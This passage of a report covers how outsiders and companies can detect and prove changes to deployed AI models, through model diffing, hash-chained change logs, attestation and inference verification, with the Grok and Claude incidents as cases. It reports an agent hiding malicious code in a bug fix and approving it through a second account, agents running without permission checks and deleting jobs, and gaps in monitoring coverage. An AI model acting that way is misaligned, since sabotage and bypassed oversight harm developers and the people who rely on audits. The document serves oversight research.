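The result is impressive for a test that takes so little work, but Kocher and colleagues already knew the 52 beliefs when they matched the words to them. Without that knowledge, a reviewer who saw "chocolate" on the list would know only that something about chocolate had changed. The results also depend on the text used. Spanish passages produced words for colors, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish that had not shown up with the English passages.

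Another method exaggerates the change and then lets the model talk. Goodfire's *model diff amplification* adds a multiple of the difference to the new model's scores:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

If an update raised a token's score from 1 to 2 and α is 3, the amplified score is 5. A behavior that the updated model would show once in many thousands of conversations may then appear often enough for a tester to notice. Kocher and colleagues point out that raising α too far makes the text incoherent before some behaviors emerge. They also cite a section on the technique in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so at least one large developer has looked at it for its own models.

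A reviewer can also detect changes by comparing only the two versions' answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared two methods that do this, one of which used a language model to spot the differences. Both detected that a fine-tuned Qwen model had begun giving harmful advice. Both missed the planted change in a Gemma model, which had learned to assume that its user was a woman, but found that its answers had become shorter and less detailed, a real side effect of the training. Both also found undocumented differences between the preview and stable releases of Google's Gemini.

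A reviewer who looks for differences between the original and changed models will always find some, and many will be due to chance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) identifies false positives as a substantial problem in this kind of audit and proposes statistical checks for them. It also argues that fixed benchmarks are poor at finding unexpected changes, because they measure only what their designers thought of. The flattering version of GPT-4o passed OpenAI's tests for this reason.

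The most detailed comparisons look at features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to a recognizable idea. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that it is hard to be sure fine-tuning caused a particular feature, since the feature may merely reflect the text the model was processing. In 2024, Anthropic researchers suggested running the old model on the new data, the new model on the old data, and the new model on the new data, then suspecting the features that appear only in the last case. They reported on the Transformer Circuits Thread that this isolated the features behind two planted backdoors, one of which made a model write flawed code. The method requires both checkpoints and the data used to train them, which a company's own reviewers can get but outsiders usually can't.

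All of these methods treat the earlier version as the standard. If someone planted a backdoor two updates ago, both versions contain it, and comparing them will not reveal it. A company can also compare the new checkpoint with much older ones, if it kept them and has reliable records of which file is which.

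## Change logs that cannot be quietly rewritten

To compare a new checkpoint with an old one, a company has to know which file is which and when each was live. It usually keeps that information in a log. Administrators can edit an ordinary log, and after an embarrassing change, they or their bosses may have a reason to do so. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect such edits, although it does not prevent them.

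### What an entry should contain

Banerjee and Aarne want AI companies to log who approved each deployment, what testing took place and how the model was meant to behave. Intended behavior is easy to leave out, but without it an investigator may be unable to tell whether a change went wrong or worked as planned.

The line that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt in April 2026 makes a good example, because the company later published most of the facts. An entry for it might have looked like this:

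| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What changed | One line added to the system prompt, capping the length of answers |
| New version | Hash of the complete new prompt |
| Models affected | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 |
| Proposed by | A named engineer |
| Approved by | A different named person |
| Reason | Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy |
| Intended behavior | Shorter answers, with no loss of coding quality |
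| Tests | Several weeks of internal testing, no loss found |
| Time | April 16, 2026, to the second |

An approver who saw three models listed beside a reason that mentioned only one might have asked why. Removing the line four days later was also a change and would need its own entry. For Grok's "white genocide" replies, xAI gave the time of the edit but never said when someone undid it.

Some layers don't have separate versions. A router that trains continuously has no single release to approve, so a company would have to log its training settings and a hash of its weights at regular intervals. For text that software fetches for each user, the log entry would cover the code that fetches it.

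### A chain of hashes

The cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta devised the basic technique for time-stamping documents, according to *NovaFabric* (2026), a proposal for sealing the records of AI agents' work. It takes three steps:

1. Hash the first entry.
2. Copy that hash into the second entry, then hash the second entry.
3. Copy the second hash into the third entry, and continue in the same way.

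Each hash now depends on everything before it. If someone later changes the approver's name in the second entry, that entry's hash changes and no longer matches the copy stored in the third entry.

A forger can repair the mismatch by recalculating every later hash, which takes a laptop less than a second for a few thousand entries. A company that keeps the whole chain to itself can therefore still rewrite it. Giving the latest hash to an outsider makes a rewrite detectable. Someone who recorded the hash on Monday can ask for the entries on Friday, recalculate Monday's hash and compare the two. Haber and Stornetta's company, Surety, printed a hash every week in the classified ads of The New York Times, so a forger would also have had to alter the copies of the newspaper held in libraries.

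Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey designed a log for a computer that an intruder might take over. The intruder can add false entries but cannot alter entries made before the takeover without being detected. This helps against a hacker or a rogue administrator, but much less against the company itself, which sets up the log and could keep copies of secret keys that the design requires it to delete.

*Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) applies the chain to models that keep changing while in use. Each hash covers the new weights (W), the previous hash and a hash of the accompanying batch of data (B), joined end to end:

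h_t = Hash(W_t ‖ h_{t−1} ‖ Hash(B_t))

Altering any old set of weights breaks every later hash, so an outside validator who has kept one hash can check the whole history. The proposal addresses the risk that a firm might later erase an inconvenient period of drift from its records. Its weakness is that everyone else has to trust a single validator. The validator would also need access to the weights, or would have to trust the company about what went into each hash.

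### Merkle trees

A hash chain makes it awkward for an outsider to check a single entry. Suppose the outsider holds only the latest hash of a log with about a million entries. To prove that the first entry is in the log, the company has to supply a hash for every later entry, about 34 megabytes in total.

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes the proof far smaller. The company hashes the entries, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one is left, called the root. With four entries, whose hashes are A, B, C and D, the tree looks like this:

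```
              root = Hash(AB, CD)
              /                 \
     AB = Hash(A, B)       CD = Hash(C, D)
        /      \              /      \
       A        B            C        D
```

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the company hands over the entry and two hashes, D and AB. The outsider hashes the entry to get C, combines C with D to get CD, and combines AB with CD to get the root. If the result matches the root the outsider already holds, the entry is in the log as the company showed it. The outsider learns nothing about the other three entries except D and AB.

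Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. A log of four entries needs two hashes, a log of eight needs three, and a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) needs 20. Each hash is 32 bytes long, so the 20-hash proof takes 640 bytes. Proofs in real systems are larger. For example, *Right to History* (2026) cites a design by Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach in which the proof for a log of 80 million events takes 3 kilobytes, while the hashes alone would take 864 bytes.

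A change log on its own hardly needs this efficiency, since a company that changed its models 100 times a day would take more than 27 years to reach a million entries. It matters much more if the company also logs what its AI agents do, as *Right to History* proposes. An agent can take thousands of actions in preparing one change, and an investigator may want to check a handful of them.

The tree also makes it quick to check that nobody has rewritten old entries. If the log above grows from four entries to six, the new root is the hash of the old root combined with the hash of the two new entries. An outsider who kept the old root needs only that one extra hash to confirm that the first four entries are unchanged. Cryptographers call this a consistency proof.

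### Outside witnesses

A company that is the only keeper of its log can still cheat by showing different versions to different people, which cryptographers call a split view. It could show a regulator a log in which an engineer made a disputed edit at 3:15 AM, and show journalists one without the edit. Both logs would pass every check described so far, because the regulator and the journalists hold different roots and neither knows about the other's.

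Certificate Transparency is the largest working system of logs designed so that no one can quietly rewrite them. Websites prove their identity to browsers with digital certificates issued by organizations called certificate authorities. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued a false certificate for Google, which someone then used to spy on people in Iran. Google engineers responded by designing public logs of certificates, built as Merkle trees. *VCT* (2026) explains that browsers, monitors and auditors can check that a certificate is in a log and that entries have only been added, never changed or removed. The logs now cover billions of certificates, and software developers have adapted the method to protect encryption keys and packages of code.

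The design of Certificate Transparency called for users' software to detect split views by comparing the roots it had received, but left the method for later work. *NovaFabric* uses a solution that Ewa Syta and colleagues proposed, in which independent witnesses sign each root before anyone accepts it. Each witness stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only if a consistency proof connects the two.

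The number of signatures required determines how many witnesses would have to cheat to approve two conflicting roots. If there are five witnesses and each root needs four signatures, two conflicting roots would need eight, so at least three witnesses would have signed both. If each root needed only three signatures, one dishonest witness would be enough. However, requiring four signatures means the log stalls whenever two witnesses are offline.

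Universities, regulators and rival AI companies could all act as witnesses for an AI company's change log. The work is light. Because witnesses handle only hashes, they would not learn the company's secrets, but they also could not tell whether an entry was true.

Certificate Transparency logs are public, so a bank can search them for certificates in its name that it never ordered. Nobody could search an AI company's sealed entries in the same way, so a bad change would stay unnoticed until users complained or an investigator asked to open the entry.

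*VCT*, a paper on proving what a chatbot said, finds a public log unsuitable for conversations because they contain private information. A public log suits change records much better, since they are few and contain no user data.

### Publishing a sealed prompt

Some companies do not want to publish their system prompts, whether to protect trade secrets or to make life harder for attackers. They could instead publish a commitment, which is a hash that fixes the text without revealing it:

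1. Before a new prompt goes live, the company generates a salt, a random string of 32 bytes.
2. It hashes the salt and the prompt together and puts the result in the witnessed log, with the time.
3. It keeps the prompt and the salt private.
4. If an investigation begins, it gives both to the investigator, who recalculates the hash. A match proves that this is the text the company committed to at that time.

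The salt stops outsiders from guessing the prompt behind a published hash. Users often get chatbots to print their prompts, so a rival might have last week's version. Without the salt, the rival could hash millions of likely edits to that version until one matched the published hash.

*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for training. Its system gathers the logs of a training run into a Merkle tree and publishes only the root, on a blockchain. Anyone who later receives an entry and its proof can check the entry against that root.

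A log of commitments would have settled several questions about Grok. In April 2025, when Grok became more guarded about Musk, xAI said it had not changed the prompt. The public could have checked this by looking for a new log entry, without xAI revealing the prompt. In July, users could have hashed the prompt xAI published on GitHub, together with its salt, and compared the result with the logged hash of the live version. A mismatch would have exposed the existence of unpublished instructions the same day.

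A hash chain is not enough if some changes are never entered in it. xAI publishes its prompts on GitHub, which runs on Git. Git links each saved version of a project to the previous one by a hash. The owner can rewrite that history, but anyone who downloaded an earlier copy can prove it. This did not help in July, because staff had not copied everything to GitHub.

The May incident is a harder case. An investigator with the prompt and salt for each version live on May 14 and 15 could have read the disputed instruction, seen when it ended, and checked whether Grok was running that instruction or xAI's new official prompt when it questioned the number of Holocaust victims. But xAI says someone circumvented the review process. If the edit also bypassed the log, the log would have held no commitment to open.

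A company might also claim to have lost a salt, so the rules would have to treat any commitment the company cannot open as a failed check. A commitment proves only that the text existed, and showing that the servers were using it takes a separate kind of proof.

### Changes that never reach the log

Anthropic reported two incidents of missing records in its August 2026 Risk Report. In one, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors used those platforms for about 133 million exchanges. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they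 would have flagged, so the gap left no record that might have led someone to discover it.

Anthropic later had a model search the conversations it had kept, and found no evidence of concerning misuse. It could run this search only because it had stored the conversations separately. A company should therefore not let one setting disable both a control and its record.

The other incident began when an employee whose AI use Anthropic was not logging gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which ran without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Staff found out because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but acknowledges that it cannot confirm this without a record. That explanation may well be right. xAI's account of May 2025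 also cannot be confirmed, but xAI did not state the limit of its evidence.

A company can close much of this gap by making its servers load only logged prompts and checkpoints. Before loading a new one, a server would calculate its hash and require proof that the log contains an entry with that hash under a root the witnesses have signed. If the proof failed, the server would keep running the last logged version. Chrome and Safari already do something similar when they reject website certificates that lack signed receipts from recognized public logs.

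Requiring a log entry for every change need not block emergency fixes. OpenAI's staff could still have patched ChatGPT's prompt on a Sunday night, because writing an entry takes seconds. They could have marked the entry as an emergency and left the approval for Monday. Reviewers could then see in the log every edit still waiting for approval, so they would be less likely to forget a postponed review.

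Engineers would have to choose whether servers accept changes while the log is down. Accepting them means an insider can disable the log before making a change, but refusing them might delay an urgent repair during an outage. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) addresses a narrower part of the problem, which is storing a receipt for each decision by AI policy software so that it survives a crash. Its prototype has no witnesses or public log, so it provides only local evidence.

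The staff who maintain the serving software could also remove the check, so changes to that software need log entries too, and outsiders would need proof of which software the servers are running. Even then, the servers can refuse only what passes through the check. A server can verify a prompt file before loading it, but a program that adds a sentence to each request afterwards would go unchecked unless the company had put that program under the same rule.

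### False reasons and spoken orders

A tamper-evident log preserves false entries as well as true ones. For example, an engineer who wants to slant a model can give "reduce off-topic answers" as the reason for an edit.

A malicious change can have a convincing log. In a July 2026 test, the UK AI Security Institute removed the usual safeguards from several models and gave them internet access. According to rud.is, one agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. It hid the code inside a genuine bug fix, then used a second account it controlled to approve the change. A log of that change would have shown a plausible reason and separate accounts for the author and approver.

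The log still makes lying riskier, because anyone making a change has to give a reason at the time, before knowing what will go wrong or what colleagues will say, and cannot revise it later. An investigator can then compare the reason with the text of the edit. xAI published its explanation of the May 2025 edit more than a day after the replies began, and nobody outside the company could compare it with anything written earlier.

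Spoken orders are harder to capture in the log. If an executive tells an engineer to add a line to the prompt, the engineer writes the entry and a colleague approves it. Every field may be accurate, yet the executive's name appears nowhere. A company could add a field for whoever requested the change and make a false answer a disciplinary offense. Engineers would then have some reason to name the executive, since a blank field would make the change look like their own idea. But an engineer who fears the executive more than a future investigation will probably leave it blank anyway.

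### Anthropic's plan for central records

OpenAI requires documentation of changes to the systems behind its High-capability models. Anthropic plans to have broader central records by January 1, 2027, partly to ensure that insiders, attackers or AI models have not manipulated its training. The company calls this goal an "eyes on everything" state. AI would search the records for insider threats and other security threats. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July adds a search for training data and processes that conflict with Claude's constitution. The policy describes such goals as public targets that the company will grade itself on, not as hard commitments.

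Central records should make it much harder for one engineer to make a change unnoticed, and AI search is the only realistic way to read that much material. Anthropic has not said in its roadmap whether the records will be tamper-evident or whether anyone outside the company will hold their hashes. Unless someone outside does, the records would protect Anthropic from its employees more than they would protect the public from its leadership. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate research, the whole industry should have controls strong enough to restrict insiders, including the chief executive. It also writes that it cannot commit to its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

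Anthropic's monitoring was incomplete when the company published its August report. One monitor checked 25% of the consequential actions that common coding agents took inside the company, but only 0.2% of the other internal traffic in which models used tools, according to rud.is. At the lower rate, the monitor would have about a 2% chance of checking any of ten suspicious actions by an insider. The monitoring passed about 50 cases a week to human reviewers. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's statement that its monitoring did not cover all employees or all use of its most sensitive computers.

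Anthropic had extended monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents by the end of August, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The post also describes a problem that more monitoring does not fix. Automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

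AI searches can miss incidents too. After its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests, Anthropic used AI agents to search its transcripts for similar cases. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January 2026, which staff found only while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, which it could do because it still had the records. This is a good reason to keep far more records than anyone expects to read.

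Outsiders investigating those incidents did not have that option. In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, US lawmakers asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them.

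## Proving which version is being served

A change log records which checkpoint and prompt a company approved, but users get their answers from whatever its servers are running. The two can differ by accident, as when Knight Capital's eighth server was left running old code, or because someone swapped a file. Companies that host other developers' models also have a motive to substitute a smaller or compressed version, which costs less to run. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of companies hosting the Kimi K2 model. Some hosts scored only 61% to 72% for similarity to a reference copy on rough measures of how the model used tools.

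### Signing a checkpoint

A hash shows whether two files are identical, but a server needs a trustworthy hash to compare with. A digital signature supplies one:

1. After approval, the company's release system hashes the checkpoint and signs the hash with a private key.
2. Staff copy the checkpoint and the signature to the servers.
3. When a server loads the file, it recalculates the hash and checks the signature with a matching public key.
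4. If the check fails, the server does not load the file.

An engineer who can copy files to the servers but cannot use the key can no longer swap in another checkpoint. The key then needs protection, so using it should require two people.

Companies often serve a quantized copy of a model, with the weights rounded to fewer bits to save memory and time. That file has a different hash from the checkpoint the safety staff tested, so the company has to test and sign each copy it serves.

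The company's own software checks the signature, so only the company has reason to trust the result. The check also covers only the weights. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed a fault in its serving software that kept the model's most likely next tokens from being chosen, and some replies to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. A signature check would have passed throughout the weeks the fault lasted, because the error was in the code that picks tokens from the model's scores.

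### Attestation by hardware

In attestation, a chip provides the evidence. As a server starts, the chip hashes each piece of software before it runs, and the hashes together form a measurement. The chip signs the measurement with a key that its manufacturer built in. An outsider can check the signature and compare the measurement with the expected one.

The outsider also has to know what software the measurement stands for. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Under the design Apple described in 2024, the company records the measurement of every production release in a public log that it can add to but not edit, and publishes the software for researchers to inspect. A user's phone encrypts each request so that only servers that attest to running a logged release can read it. To run an altered version on users' requests, an employee would first have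 to add it to the log, where researchers could find it.

Apple both makes the chips and runs the service, so users still have to trust Apple's hardware. A company that buys its chips from another manufacturer separates those roles, but it still has physical access to the machines, which makes attacks on the chips easier.

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and protecting all of that hardware is difficult. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes a method in which an ordinary GPU does the heavy calculation and a small protected area of another chip checks the result. Checking was 11 to 20 times faster than repeating the calculation inside the protected area. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, see protected hardware as a promising way to prove which model is being served, partly because their classifiers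 did no better than chance at telling a quantized model from the original by its text. However, outsiders cannot impose this hardware, because the company running the servers has to adopt it.

Attestation covers the system prompt only if the company includes the prompt in the measured software. In that case, changing one word changes the measurement. If the software fetches the prompt from a database after starting, an employee can rewrite it and the attestation will still be valid.

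### Why identical requests give different numbers

Rerunning a request on the approved model is an imperfect way to check an answer. Even when the approved model produced the original answer, the two runs often differ, because computers round numbers as they go and the order of the additions affects the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and then 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total, 100.8, rounds to 101.

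On a GPU, the order of calculations depends partly on how many users' requests the server is processing together, which changes with traffic. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the software picks next when two have almost equal scores, and the rest of the answer then builds on that token. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times through a large Qwen model, always taking the token with the highest score, and got 80 different answers. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), results can differ even on the same hardware if it schedules the work differently.

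A cheating company could blame a mismatch on rounding. Verification therefore has to measure whether a mismatch is too large for rounding to explain.

### Recomputing a sample of answers

Inference verification means recomputing some of a service's answers from the reference weights. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose this arrangement:

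1. The company logs every request and answer, along with the model release, the code version and the seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices.
2. A separate server picks logged answers at random and recomputes them with a trusted copy of the model.
3. Security staff investigate any large discrepancies.

The second server processes the finished text in one pass and gets the scores at every position, instead of writing the answer again word by word. This makes checking several times more efficient than generating.

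Karvonen and colleagues' method relies on how common serving software chooses a token. The software adds random noise to each candidate's score and takes the candidate with the highest total. A verifier with the same seed can generate the same noise:

total = model's score + temperature × noise

margin = highest total − total of the token the user received

Suppose the verifier's totals are 5.00 for "cat" and 4.98 for "dog". If the user received "dog", the margin is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. If the user received a word with a total of 2.00, the margin is 3.00, which rounding is unlikely to explain. The verifier averages the margins over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs, including runs on different GPUs.

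Over 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The researchers tested the method on three models with 8 billion to 30 billion parameters:

| What was wrong with the service | Tokens needed to detect it |
|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | About 300 |
| Wrong random seed | 100 to 500 |
| Model's working memory rounded to 8 bits | Typically 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand; unreliable for one model when honest runs came from mixed GPUs |

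These results allow a false alarm in 1% of checks. At that rate, a company running 10,000 checks a day would have about 100 false alarms to investigate, so it would probably choose a stricter threshold and use more tokens per check. A second method compares compressed records of the model's internal activity. It detected 4-bit rounding from two tokens, but the company has to save those records as it generates each answer.

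The test cases were compression, wrong settings and planted bugs. A fine-tune that slants a model on one political subject could be harder to detect, because it might barely change most answers, and the sample would have to include some that changed noticeably.

Rechecking a sample of answers can also miss a model swap that affects only a few messages. If a company rechecks 1% of its answers, a swapped model that serves everyone for an hour will almost certainly turn up in the sample. If the swapped model answers only 20 messages from one person, the chance that the company rechecks any of them is about 18%.

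Rinberg and colleagues designed their system against a thief who controls a server and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. They estimate that it would slow the theft of a 30-billion-parameter model at least 200-fold. They report a false-alarm rate of under 1% in the abstract but 0.01% in the list of contributions, a large difference when planning how many staff will handle alarms. They assume that nobody has corrupted the verification server, the logs or the random selection, which is reasonable if the threat is a single rogue engineer but not if it is an executive who controls all three.

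Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, objects that any allowance for rounding lets a cheater hide messages or unreported work. Cankaya found that an auditor can reproduce a result bit for bit if the company records enough about how it ran the request. The auditor does not need the same GPU, because software can imitate its rounding. *EigenAI* (2026) instead controls the serving software so that every run gives the same result, and any dispute can be settled by checking whether the results are identical. Exact matching is the stronger test, but a company with several types of GPU may not have the control or records it requires.

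### Proof without the weights

Recomputing an answer requires the weights, which a company will not give to its customers. With a zero-knowledge proof, the company can publish a commitment to its weights, as it could for a sealed prompt, and then prove that an answer came from those weights without revealing them.

For a model with 13 billion parameters, Karvonen and colleagues cite 986 seconds to prepare the commitments and 803 seconds to produce a proof for each pass through the model. At that rate, the commitments and proofs for a 2,000-token answer would take about 41 days.

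*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a sample of the calculation. In its test on Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, one request took about 13.9 hours, after a one-time setup of 5.4 hours. Most of the 13.9 hours went to running the model in whole-number arithmetic, while sealing the calculation and proving the sample took 21 minutes. Checking the proof took 46 seconds on an ordinary processor, without the weights.

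The proof covered five of the calculation's 163 chunks. If someone had tampered with only one chunk, a random choice of five would include it about 3% of the time. A completely different model would be much easier to catch, because nearly every chunk would be wrong. At these speeds, a regulator could use the method for an occasional spot check, but no company could use it on every answer.

### Anthropic's prototype

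Anthropic reported on October 19, 2026, that it had built an inference verification prototype that runs on the systems serving real users and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, coauthored both *DiFR* and the paper on weight theft.

While building the prototype, Anthropic also began signing all of its internal token traffic. A signature lets the receiving system detect whether anything altered the text on the way. Anthropic wrote that signing had already caught "one extremely rare, benign integrity glitch".

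The glitch is encouraging because it suggests that the signatures can detect a very rare fault in real traffic. It doesn't show whether they would catch an insider who has access to the signing keys. Anthropic did not publish the prototype's error rates, its cost or the share of answers it checks. The results go to Anthropic's staff, so customers still have to trust the company about which model they are using.

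### What a match leaves open

| Method | What it can prove | Who can rely on it | Does it cover the system prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed checkpoint | A server loaded a file that the key holder approved | The company | Only if the company signs prompts too |
| Attestation | A server started with particular software | Anyone who trusts the chip maker and can identify the software | Only if the prompt is part of the measurement |
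| Inference verification | Sampled answers fit the reference weights and the recorded request | Anyone who has the weights and trusts the logs | Only if someone compares the recorded prompt with the approved one |
| Zero-knowledge proof | An answer came from the committed weights | Anyone with the commitment | Only if the company commits to the prompt too |

The prompt is the easiest part to overlook. If xAI had verified Grok's "white genocide" replies in May 2025 by rerunning the requests exactly as its servers received them, the requests would have included the edited prompt, so the recomputed replies would have matched and the check would have passed. To catch the edit, the verifier would have had to compare the prompt in the requests with the approved one in the change log.

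Checking the weights alone could not show whether a request went to Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which share weights but not safeguards.

As with a plain hash, a match is not evidence that the model behaves well. If the approved checkpoint contains a backdoor, even a perfect verification system will pass the backdoored model.

### Pinned versions and customers' own copies

Customers can also limit a developer's power to change a model. Developers that sell access through a programming interface often let customers pin a version, which means choosing a dated release and staying on it. A hospital can then keep using the version it has tested while the developer releases others, and test the next one before switching.

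Pinning a model version relies on the developer's promise to serve that version, because the developer still runs the servers. The developer can change the filters and serving software around the pinned weights, and it eventually retires old versions. People using a chat app usually cannot pin a version.

A customer gets much stronger protection by running its own copy on machines the developer cannot reach. Anyone can do this with a model whose weights are public, but developers of closed models rarely allow it. Anthropic supplied models to the US military on terms that came close to allowing this, and in 2026 they went to court over whether Anthropic could still alter the models.

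### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to label the company a supply chain risk. In a March 2 memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic could disable the model or alter its behavior during a military operation.

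Anthropic answered with a declaration from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, describing how the arrangement worked. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats these points as undisputed:

- Anthropic's role in deployment ends when it provides the model to the department or its contractor.
- It cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model, or see the department's prompts.
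- A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic can only replace it with a newly trained one.
- The department and outside cloud providers test each new model before approving it.

Ramasamy had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the government did not contradict him, even though it had access to its own systems and strong reason to do so.

The government changed its argument. On March 17, Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In a declaration a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only model updates. By the summary judgment stage, the government was concerned that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version.

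That is the stronger technical argument. A customer that holds its own copy is safe from silent changes until it accepts the next model, when it has to rely on its tests. The court noted that the government had never explained in its record why testing would fail to find hidden biases. Some evidence supports the government's concern, since auditors in Lamerton and Roger's experiments could not find a secret loyalty unless they already knew whom it favored. But this risk comes with every supplier's model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left the government's distrust of Anthropic, which the court did not accept as grounds for the label. On August 27 the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

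Hegseth had also labeled Anthropic a risk under a second law, and that case went to a federal appeals court in Washington. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that even setting aside a "kill switch in real time", the Pentagon would still worry that the model was unpredictable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). On September 25 the court upheld the second label, with one judge dissenting. Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

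## Detecting changes from outside the company

The Defense Department could test each new Claude model on its own systems before accepting it. Most people who use a chatbot have only its answers, the prompts and release notes the company publishes, and any records they kept. These can be enough to show that a model's behavior changed, and sometimes when, but explaining the change is much harder.

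### Published prompts

When a company publishes its prompts on GitHub, anyone can see which words each edit added or removed. In July 2025 Grok 4 had trouble with questions about its surname, because it has none and its web searches turned up the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI responded by instructing Grok not to trust outside sources about its identity, and later added the words "even when asked". Willison followed these edits line by line. To compare the prompts for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in the same way, he had Claude Code split Anthropic's page of published prompts into files with invented edit dates. The Future of Life Institute notes that the published text omits the descriptions of Claude's tools, so it is not the whole prompt.

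Comparisons like these can quickly suggest a cause. On July 8, 2025, as users complained that Grok had moved to the right, Lucas Hansen pointed to an edit xAI had made to its prompt the day before. Hansen cofounded CivAI, a nonprofit that teaches people about AI's capabilities and dangers. The edit told Grok to assume that media opinions were biased, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Its timing and wording fit Hansen's explanation but could not prove that it caused the shift.

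New York Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through xAI's API, the interface that software developers use, and supplied prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the July 6 prompt, it answered that the left had been linked to more violent incidents. By July 11, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, although Grok still leaned left on social issues such as abortion. A version for businesses, without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers. Because the reporters changed the prompt themselves, they could attribute the differences to it with some confidence.

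The experiment could recreate only the prompts xAI had published. On July 10 Willison guessed that two published lines had caused the antisemitic posts. He corrected this two days later, when xAI, citing "multiple ablations and experiments", blamed unpublished lines. He also reported that the programmer Ian Bicking doubted a prompt edit alone could push other companies' models into racism. If Bicking is right, the model's training was part of the cause, which no prompt repository would show.

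Nobody outside xAI can confirm that the prompt on GitHub is the one in use. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) studied nine companies that sell access to their own models, including xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. None gave outsiders a way to check that the system answering them was the one described in its safety documents. Outsiders also have to trust the company that the model name returned with an answer is accurate. The paper found that Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a hash and keeps old versions available, so the technical obstacles can be overcome.

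Even an accurate prompt may not explain a model's behavior. Grok 4 searched for Musk's views before answering questions, although its official prompt did not tell it to consider them, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*.

### Extracting the prompt

If a company does not publish a chatbot's prompt, users can ask the chatbot to print it. Users found the line protecting Musk and Trump in Grok's prompt this way in February 2025. But a chatbot can invent a plausible prompt, as Grok may have done in May.

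A refusal is hard to interpret too. In July 2025 a user asked Grok 4 Heavy, then xAI's most expensive version, for its prompt. It said it could not show it, and then agreed that it had instructions to keep it secret. Willison first reported this as a deliberate block. He later added that the website might have failed to display the prompt because of its formatting, and that Grok might have given other users the ordinary Grok 4's prompt after finding it on the web.

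If several people ask in new conversations and get the same long text word for word, the model is unlikely to have invented it, because invented text usually varies in wording. But if the model is copying a web page, everyone may get the same wrong text. Turning off web search, where the product allows it, removes that possibility.

People can also misread an extracted prompt. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* mentions a Reddit user who found instructions to be brief in Claude Code's prompt after Anthropic said it had removed its length limit. The phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", differ from the line Anthropic published and withdrew. The user may have found other instructions that Anthropic had never promised to remove.

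### The audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions

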